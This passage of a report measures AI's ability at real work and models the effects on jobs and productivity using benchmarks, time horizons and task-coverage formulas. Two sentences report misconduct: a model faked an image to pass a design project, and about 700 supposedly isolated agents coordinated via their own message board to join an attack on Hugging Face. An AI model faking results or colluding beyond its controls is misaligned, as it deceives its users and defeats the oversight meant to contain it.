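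Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported results for newer models that November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

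The score of zero tasks understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the score can stay at zero however much work AI takes over. The same problem arises with a task list that includes only the work people still do.

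### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of computer tasks and records how long they take. It then has the AI attempt each task six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve can be written as

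p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and β at 1, the AI would have an 80 percent chance on a 2-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour one. The horizon measures difficulty and says nothing about how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than a person would.

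When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

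METR needed the new tasks because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That set had 228 tasks, 31 of which took 8 hours or longer. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the same factor, and that error were as large as the normal variation between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon would then range from about 12 to 62 hours.

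The same proportional increase in the time horizon can require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. He points out that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

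METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do half of all work that takes people 27 hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, and an experienced employee would often have been faster. The November update included some tasks that require judgment, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

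Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not predict at all how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety could not fit time horizons to the Remote Labor Index, because AI did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer. AI could finish digital art or coding that takes people hours in minutes, but it could not transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. The median project on the index took a person 11.5 hours, and the best AI completed about one in six projects.

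Work inside companies may show an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap in this direction is plausible, since METR also found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

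### Why the figures differ so much

| Test | Type of work | Human time per task | Standard for success | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours on average | At least as good as the paid professional's work | People | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Office work from 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | Better than or equal to an expert's work | People | 74% of comparisons (February 2026) |
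| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours on average | Correct against a list of facts | AI | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Work at a research group | Not stated | Acceptable from an employee | People | No tasks; Fable 5.2 met 82% of checklist items (November 2026) |
| METR's time horizons | Mostly software | Minutes to many hours | Passes a check, half the time | Mostly automatic | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |

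GDPval has the tidiest setup of the office tests. The AI gets full instructions and only the files it needs, then submits its work once. Real office workers have to find the right files, ask what the client wants and respond to comments. The Remote Labor Index is just as tidy, but Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about the client's business. They expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change how people do their jobs more than it would replace them, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking.

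The performance bar can affect the score more than the choice of AI does. Epoch's November results come to 82 percent when scored by checklist items, but zero when scored by finished tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval, but that includes ties, which made up 21 percent of comparisons. Graders preferred the AI's work in only half of the comparisons and the human experts' work in 29 percent.

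None of these tests measures what percentile of professionals AI matches, which definitions like "Competent AGI" require. The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work on each project with that of the one freelancer who did it. A second freelancer might also fail to match the first on some projects, so a typical professional would not necessarily score 100 percent. To place AI at the 50th or 90th percentile, testers would need several professionals to do every project, which would be expensive because a project takes 29 hours on average.

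Scores also depend on how many attempts the AI gets and how many of them must succeed. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was about its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its chance on each of the mixed tasks was one half. With one attempt per task, it would score 50 percent. With five attempts, it would score 66 percent if it only had to succeed once, but an employer would need someone to pick out a successful attempt. If it had to succeed all five times, it would score 34 percent.

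Grading is another source of error. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its scores for older models matched the human graders' scores. For newer models, it passed far more projects than the human graders did: 17.9 percent versus 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 percent versus 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that wasn't in its 3D model. A grader would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so AI grading is better for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

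Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94 percent of the time, but nearly all the projects failed at the time. Two graders who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. It would be more useful to know how often a second grader passed the projects that the first had passed.

The choice of jobs may be the largest difference. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the tasks in O*NET. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent, and 208 of 923 occupations. They covered 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells benchmarks, so it benefits from showing that more are needed. It also counted only public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered. None of the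 tests in the table cover physical work.

### From a benchmark score to a claim about coverage

A benchmark score can support a limited claim about what share of tasks AI can do. The Remote Labor Index is a good example because its projects and grading are well documented.

Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects, or about 16 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 21 percent. The interval assumes that the projects are a random sample of similar work, which is not quite true because freelancers chose which of their old projects to sell to the researchers, for an average of $41 each.

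Given a complete brief, up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 and no human help, the best AI tested in July 2026 could match the paid professional's work on between 12 and 21 percent of self-contained freelance projects of these types. The index supports little beyond claims of this kind, so the number should be stated with its conditions.

Extending the claim to a larger body of work requires an estimate of how much of that work the benchmark represents. Let *s* be that share and *c* the success rate. If nothing is known about the rest, AI might be able to do none of it or all of it, so coverage lies between

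*s·c* and *s·c* + (1 − *s*).

If the projects represent 60 percent of the money clients spend on remote freelance work, and *c* is 12 percent for the lower limit and 21 percent for the upper one, AI could do between 7 and 53 percent of that work by value. If the projects represent 2 percent of all the hours people work in the economy, the range becomes 0.2 to 98 percent, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it requires further evidence or assumptions. For example, if half of all working hours are physical and AI can do none of that work, the upper limit falls to 48 percent.

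The 60 and 2 percent figures are invented, and anyone making such a claim would have to estimate the real shares. The formula also assumes that success rates on the benchmark carry over to similar work outside it. If real briefs are vaguer than those in the index, even the lower limit could be too high.

The score counts projects rather than pay. If Fable 5's 38 projects had each cost the median of $200, they would make up about 5 percent of the $144,000 total cost of all the projects. The true share is probably higher, because AI did at least as well on longer projects as on shorter ones, and longer projects tended to cost more.

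Clients could lose money by using AI even if it can do 16 percent of projects. A client who tried Fable 5 on all 240 projects and spent the full $150 each time would pay $36,000. The 38 successes would save about $22,800 in freelancers' fees if those projects were of average price, so the client would lose money even before paying someone to check the work. Actual runs may cost less than the full budget, and a client who knew in advance which projects AI could do would save far more. Mazeika and colleagues define a measure of savings that assumes this knowledge. It takes the cheaper of the human and the AI for every project and leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

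AI could also affect work on the other 84 percent of projects. A project usually involves several steps, and one bad result can ruin it. If every project had five steps and AI succeeded at each one 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 17 percent of projects, close to Fable 5's score. A freelancer who used AI for the steps it could do might finish the same project in much less time, but the automation rate would not include the time saved.

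## Moving from tasks to whole jobs and firms

AI that covers 90 percent of tasks cannot take over 90 percent of jobs, unless its gaps all fall in the same few jobs. An employer can do without a person only if AI can do every essential part of the work. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call these parts a job's core tasks. If a job has *n* core tasks, and AI covers each one with probability *b*, independently of the others, it covers the whole job with probability

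*b*ⁿ.

With ten core tasks and 90 percent coverage, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With 99 percent coverage it is about 90 percent.

| Core tasks in the job | Jobs AI covers fully at 50% task coverage | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |

If each job has ten tasks, raising AI's coverage of tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds more fully covered jobs than raising it from zero to 90 percent. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation on average, though many are probably not core. Edhan and Hellman also show that when coverage is close to 100 percent, the share of jobs that still need a person is roughly the average number of core tasks per job times the share of tasks AI cannot do. With ten core tasks per job and 99 percent coverage, about 10 percent of jobs would still need a person.

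The values of *b* and *n* have to come from the same task list. A job can be divided into ten narrow tasks at 90 percent coverage or five broad tasks at 81 percent, and both give 35 percent. Using the 90 percent figure with five broad tasks incorrectly gives 59 percent.

### Coverage that clusters in certain jobs

The formula assumes that AI's gaps fall at random, and the result changes a great deal if they don't. In the earlier example of 90 percent coverage and ten tasks per job, AI fully covers no jobs if every job contains exactly one task it cannot do. It fully covers 90 percent of jobs if all the gaps are in the other tenth. In an intermediate case, AI might cover 99 percent of the tasks in half of all jobs and 81 percent in the other half, and would then fully cover about 51 percent of jobs.

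Clustering makes the largest proportional difference when coverage is low. At 50 percent coverage, the formula implies that AI can do every task in only one in a thousand ten-task jobs. If AI instead covers 99 percent of tasks in a fifth of jobs and about 38 percent in the rest, average coverage is still 50 percent, but AI can do every core task in 18 percent of jobs. AI that is well short of general could therefore take over those jobs entirely.

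AI use does cluster, as Massenkoff and McCrory's data on Claude showed. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) expect AI agents to increase this clustering, because an agent can carry out a whole workflow from a goal, including the coordination between tasks that used to need a person. In their example, AI bookkeepers close the monthly books at 80 percent of human quality, and one human reviewer catches the errors of fifty of them. The firm then abolishes the bookkeeping role and keeps a small team for exceptions. The example is hypothetical, and the paper's exposure scores rest on benchmark results and assumed adoption rates, so Gupta and Kumar give reasons to expect clustering but don't measure it.

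### What happens to the leftover tasks

The formula counts the jobs AI can do entirely, which is different from the number of people an employer can do without. Suppose a law firm has ten paralegals who each do the same ten equally long tasks, and AI can do nine of those tasks. AI can't do any of the jobs entirely, since every paralegal still has one task left, but the remaining work adds up to one full-time job. If the firm can give all of it to one paralegal and has nothing else for the other nine to do, it can let them go.

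Regrouping is harder when the leftover tasks require different skills. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulates the redesign of a team with six roles and eight posts. AI could do nine tasks that took 84.9 of the team's 296 weekly hours, equal to more than two full-time posts, but the redesign removed only one post and kept all six roles. In one role, the remaining tasks filled only 25.75 of 37 hours, and the redesign added new ones, such as checking AI-generated reports for plausible but wrong conclusions.

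*The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that the leftover cases may also be harder than average. Suppose AI handles 80 percent of a firm's invoices, but each of the others takes a person three times as long as a routine one. Those harder invoices already accounted for 43 percent of the labor, so the firm saves 57 percent of it instead of 80.

### O-ring production

This report has so far assumed that doing one task well has no effect on the value of the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which it does, and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of every step together to get a product's value, so one bad step can ruin the product.

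Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker whose job has *n* tasks. The economist Alex Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The worker has *h* hours and splits them equally, so each task gets *h/n* hours and reaches a quality of *a·h/n*, where *a* is the worker's productivity. Output is

(*a·h/n*)ⁿ.

If the firm automates *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker spreads the same hours over the other *n − k*, and output becomes

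*θ*ᵏ · (*a·h*/(*n − k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Comparing the two expressions gives the lowest AI quality at which automation raises output. For a job with ten tasks:

| Tasks automated | Lowest AI quality that raises output, relative to the worker's old quality | Output if AI matches the worker's old quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.6 times as high |
| 5 | 50% | 32 times as high |
| 9 | 77% | 10 times as high |
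| 10 | 100% | Unchanged |

AI can be much worse than the worker at a task and still raise output, because the worker has more time for the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. The multiples in the last column are unrealistically large because quality in the model rises in proportion to time without limit, but a lawyer who spends ten times as long on a contract does not review it ten times as well. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it means a worker's pay can rise while AI takes over most of the job.

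Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure ratings, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks complement each other. That holds only as long as people still do some of the tasks. Imas points out that firms have the strongest reason to automate the last task. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains little from it while it still needs the worker for 19 others. When only one task is left, spending the same $10 million saves the worker's whole salary. One reader of Imas's post concluded that office workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then be displaced abruptly.

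Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers than about management consultants, though consultants have higher exposure ratings. A consultant's job combines seven or eight tasks, including research, slides and client meetings. Long-haul trucking consists mostly of driving, so a single advance could automate most of the job. Even for consultants, higher productivity protects jobs only if clients buy enough extra work as it gets cheaper.

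### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay can rise in one occupation and fall in another even when machines take over the same share of tasks in each. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to how much skill the remaining tasks require. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises pay because fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, while automating the hard tasks lowers pay because more people qualify.

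They compare what happened when computers took over the routine work of two groups of American clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
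| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, pay rose 39 percent in one occupation, which lost almost a third of its jobs, and fell 13 percent in the other, which nearly tripled in size. A rating of exposure to computers would have treated the two occupations alike.

Autor and Thompson checked whether the pattern held across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, field-specific words. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to others, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have the reverse. Separately, occupations with a net loss of tasks also tended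 to shrink.

These are correlations over four decades in which much else changed. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because their productivity grew faster than demand for their work. The growth of online shopping could explain some of the demand for inventory clerks. Still, the result is a good reason to record which tasks AI covers in each occupation as well as how many. If AI does the hardest part of a job, employment in that job could grow while the people who trained for it earn less.

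### The cost of checking

When AI does a task, someone may have to check the result. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) has a simple formula for the human time a firm still needs, as a share of what it needed before:

(1 − *r*) + (*v* + *e·f*) · *r*,

where *r* is the share of work AI completes, *v* is the time to check a piece of work, *e* is the error rate and *f* is the time to fix an error. Both times are fractions of the time a person would take to do the work from scratch. If AI completes 90 percent of contract reviews, checking takes a fifth as long as reviewing, and a lawyer has to redo one in ten, the firm still needs 37 percent of the original hours. If checking took nine tenths as long as reviewing, the firm would save nothing.

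Firms can reduce this cost by checking several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final result. Suppose a report has three steps that each take a person 15 minutes, and each check takes 10 minutes. The AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at the first and third steps but only 60 percent of the time at the second. Whenever a check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain at no cost.

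Considered on its own, the middle step should stay with the person, because checking the AI's attempts until one succeeds would take 17 minutes on average. But if the person does that step, the AI's other two steps need separate checks, and the total comes to 37 minutes. If the AI does all three, checking takes only 21 minutes. The AI therefore gets the middle step, even though the person does it better, because this avoids separate checks on the steps before and after it.

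This can also make AI progress look slow and then sudden. If the AI were equally reliable at all three steps, a firm would gain nothing by using it until its reliability passed about 57 percent. At 65 percent, the cheapest choice would be to give it all three steps.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of such chains in data on how people use Claude. AI did consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given type of step when it also did the neighboring ones. Among workflows with equal exposure, AI did less of the work where the exposed steps were scattered. Most occupations have no official record of the order of their tasks, so the researchers used a language model to generate it. They found the same clustering in a set of business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

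Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. The cost of having AI do a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking depends on human time and expertise. They worry most about work that AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Firms may use AI for this work anyway and leave it unchecked, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm. The need for checking therefore protects jobs only where firms check the work.

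They also argue that automating entry-level work reduces the future supply of checkers, since people become experts by doing routine work first. The paper is theoretical and does not measure either cost. In some fields, computers can already check work at low cost by running a program's tests or verifying a mathematical proof. Elsewhere, using AI to check AI can give false confidence. For example, the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was too generous.

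### Firms of people, firms of AI and firms of both

Everything above assumes that a human firm decides which tasks to hand over to AI. AI agents might instead form their own firms and compete with it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models this by separating two abilities. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefit of adding people.

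In their example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*L* · e^(1.75·*m*/(1+*m*)) · (1+*m*)^(*c*−1).

*L* is the firm's competence, which depends on its workers' average skills and falls if any one skill is weak. *c* is their average coordination. The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term represents output lost to coordination. When *c* is below one, output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is six workers if *c* is 0.75. When *c* is above one, a larger firm is always more productive, and one giant firm can outperform all the small ones.

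The economy in the example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve have a coordination score of 0.75. The other two people are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, compared with 5 for a balanced team of coders and writers. The best arrangement is two firms, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. The specialists earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone, so a test of individual skill would miss most of what they contribute.

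Imas and colleagues then add AI at four levels of ability:

| Regime | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Effect on the fourteen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average, but not above the best person at every task | At least average, but below 1 | All keep working for lower pay |
| Supercompetent AI | Above everyone's | No higher than 1 | Coordinators earn 0.48 working with AI; specialists earn 0.39 in human teams |
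| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | Specialists keep working in a small niche market; some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Above everyone's | Above 1 and above everyone's | Specialists keep working in the niche market; coordinators lose their jobs |

At minimal AGI, the AI matches the average person working alone, so a good human team still produces far more per member than a team of AI copies. But firms can make as many copies as they like, and the extra output drives down the price of what people produce. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Total pay drops by nearly a third, but the unemployment rate doesn't change because all fourteen people still have jobs.

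People do lose their jobs in two further versions of the example, in which the lowest wage anyone will accept is 1 rather than 0.25. In one, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators. As the AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4, the firm steadily replaces its 4.58 specialists (the model allows fractions of a worker) until none are left. In the other, people and AI work in separate firms. The AI scores 4 at both tasks, and its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the coordination score reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once.

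This follows from the formula, in which a balanced team of specialists produces 13.8 per person. At a coordination of 0.80, the best AI firm produces 12.2 per copy, so the human teams are cheaper even if each person earns slightly more than a copy costs. Around 0.85, the AI firm also reaches 13.8. Beyond that point, the human teams could compete only by accepting pay below 1, and they refuse to. More generally, Imas and colleagues find that displacement is gradual when mixed teams of people and AI outperform separate ones, and sudden when separate teams are better.

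The sudden case bears on whether AI could displace many workers before it is general. The AI in this case is less than half as good as each specialist at their own task, and it coordinates less well than the human coordinators. It still replaces every specialist, because people refuse to work for less and so lose their jobs instead of taking a pay cut. Gradual replacement could also happen quickly if AI is improving fast, since a 10 percent rise in the AI's skill was enough to remove all the specialists from the mixed firm.

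Imas and colleagues stress that these results illustrate a model and are not forecasts. They chose the skill scores, the 1.75 and the lowest acceptable wages, and nobody knows whether a real worker's coordination is closer to 0.75 or 0.95. The best human firm in the example has seven members, while some real companies employ hundreds of thousands. The fourteen people also never learn new skills or move to new kinds of work. The fall from 4.15 to 2.90 shows that wages can drop without job losses, but not how far they would drop in practice.

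Evidence suggests that AI agents still coordinate poorly with one another. In one set of tests, teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. One estimate implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though it leaves out the time a larger team saves.

This could change quickly, and some of these results date from 2025. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite the incident as a failure of organizational control, but it also shows that agents can organize on a large scale without anyone designing them to. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute,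 describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The work suggests that better rules can make a group of agents more capable even if the individual models stay the same.

An improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could therefore reorganize an industry already close to the tipping point. Imas and colleagues recommend testing how output changes with the number of AI copies while computing power per copy stays fixed. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do not measure this.

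## Calculating the gain in output from partial coverage

Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labor and capital, to measure how much a new technology adds to the economy. Many estimates of AI's effect on TFP use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when a task gets slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage fall in the task's cost multiplied by the task's share of all spending.

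If a bakery spends 5 percent of its budget on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10 percent cheaper, the bakery saves 0.5 percent of its budget and can bake about 0.5 percent more bread. Hulten's theorem applies the same arithmetic to a whole economy with competitive markets. For small changes, the elasticity of substitution across tasks doesn't affect the result.

### The formula and where it fails

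Applied to AI, the theorem gives

TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of tasks affected × diffusion × cost saving per task.

The labor share is in the formula because the share of tasks covers only work that people did before AI, weighted by pay, and labor accounts for about 60 percent of spending. Take the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues again, with 30 percent of tasks affected and diffusion of 40 percent. Each use of AI lowers the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of 36 percent. The gain is

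0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also makes it worthwhile to build more capital. In the same scenario, the rental price of capital rises 4.6 percent, and each 1 percent rise leads to about 3 percent more capital. GDP is then 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Forecasts of TFP and GDP can therefore differ by a factor of two or more even when they assume the same effects from AI.

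Hulten's formula breaks down for large changes because it keeps every task's share of spending at its starting level. With σ below one, that share shrinks as a task gets cheaper, so each further price cut matters less. Suppose the tasks AI does start with a share *a* of all spending, and their cost falls to a fraction *p* of its old level. If wages and the price of capital stay the same, productivity rises by a factor of exactly

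[ a · p^(1−σ) + (1 − a) ]^(−1/(1−σ)).

In the middle scenario, *a* is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 7.2 percent of spending. With σ at 0.5, the two formulas give these results:

| Fall in the cost of the tasks AI does | Gain by Hulten's formula | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 18% | 11% |
| 99% | 39% | 14% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 16% |

Hulten's formula is accurate enough for a 36 percent saving but badly wrong for AI that does the work almost for free. If σ were above one, the formula would understate the gain rather than overstate it.

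### Two forecasts from one formula

In 2024, economists used this formula to make forecasts that differed about tenfold. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released as a working paper in 2024) predicted that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs alongside those of Korinek and colleagues.

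| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does profitably (for Korinek and colleagues, diffusion) | 23% | 50% | 40% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.45 in logarithms (36%) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 3.1% in 6 years |

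No single input accounts for the whole gap. Replacing Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's triples the forecast to 2 percent. Replacing the share of profitable tasks as well raises it to 4.3 percent, and the remaining inputs account for the rest. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios span a wider range, from a gain of 0.7 percent by 2030 in the most cautious to 13.4 percent in the most extreme.

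The evidence on exposure now favors Aghion and Bunel. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated about 15 percent of tasks as exposed to a language model alone and 47 to 56 percent as exposed with extra software. Companies have since built much of that software, including agents that search a firm's files and operate its programs, so the higher range is the better guide, though Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is slightly above it.

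The share of tasks that AI does profitably is harder to judge. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a 2024 paper by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. A general language model costs far less to start using, so the true share is probably higher. But actual use is still well below exposure. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data on computer and mathematical occupations, it was about a third of theoretical exposure. That is between the two forecasts' figures, and most of the forecast decade remains.

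A cost saving of 40 percent is more plausible than one of 27 percent, even if checking the AI's work uses up some of the time saved, because the exposure ratings include only tasks whose time AI could at least halve. If half of tasks are exposed, AI does a third of those profitably, and the other inputs are Aghion and Bunel's, the gain over ten years is 3.8 percent. This rough estimate is almost six times Acemoglu's forecast and a little over half of Aghion and Bunel's.

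Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. METR's finding that AI does worse on messier tasks supports this concern. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu presents the forecast as covering AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. The formula does count only savings on existing tasks, so any gains from new products and faster research must be added to its estimate.

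### The ceiling that bottlenecks impose

A task is a bottleneck if it limits output no matter how cheap the other tasks become. When σ is below one, every task that AI cannot do is a bottleneck. A simple economy, which is the author's own illustration and not a published forecast, shows how tightly these bottlenecks limit output. It has workers but no capital, all tasks have equal weight, and every worker is equally good at all of them. AI then becomes able to do a share *f* of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts.

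Measure each task's output relative to its starting level, so that every task and the total all start at 1. In the output formula of the task model, each task's output has the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one. As the output of AI's tasks goes to infinity, their terms in the sum therefore go to zero, and only the share 1 − *f* that people still do is left. If workers cannot move, output in each of those tasks stays at 1, and total output becomes

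(1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

If workers can move, the ones AI displaced join the remaining tasks. Each of these then has 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labor as before, which multiplies total output by the same amount:

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks AI does for free | σ = 0.5, workers cannot move | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers cannot move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
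| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

These are upper limits for each level of coverage, since real AI costs something to run. The last few tasks matter most. If σ is 0.5 and workers can move between tasks, raising coverage from zero to 90 percent multiplies output by 100, and the next nine points multiply it by 100 again.

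The gap between the columns shows how much output depends on displaced workers finding other work. AI that covers half of all tasks is a long way from general, but in this economy it replaces people in half of their work. Output quadruples if those people move to the other half of the tasks and only doubles if they find no other work.

Published estimates of the maximum gain in output can look low because they assume that workers don't move to other tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate the gain from free and unlimited software. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent. They also calculate the gain if AI did all cognitive work for free. They take cognitive work to be half of all labor and a third of GDP, and with σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by just under a fifth.

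Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19 percent, from a later article by Charles Jones in which cognitive labor is half of all inputs. The formula for workers who cannot move gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of every other task constant, so the displaced half of the workforce produces nothing. If those people instead doubled the labor in the remaining human tasks, with the same elasticity and no extra capital, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. That is more than twice the published figure, though still modest for an economy with free and unlimited cognitive work.

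### How large the elasticity is

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity σ. In Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work, GDP rises by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3, but becomes 3.4 times as large when σ is 0.75. There is no ceiling when σ is one or more.

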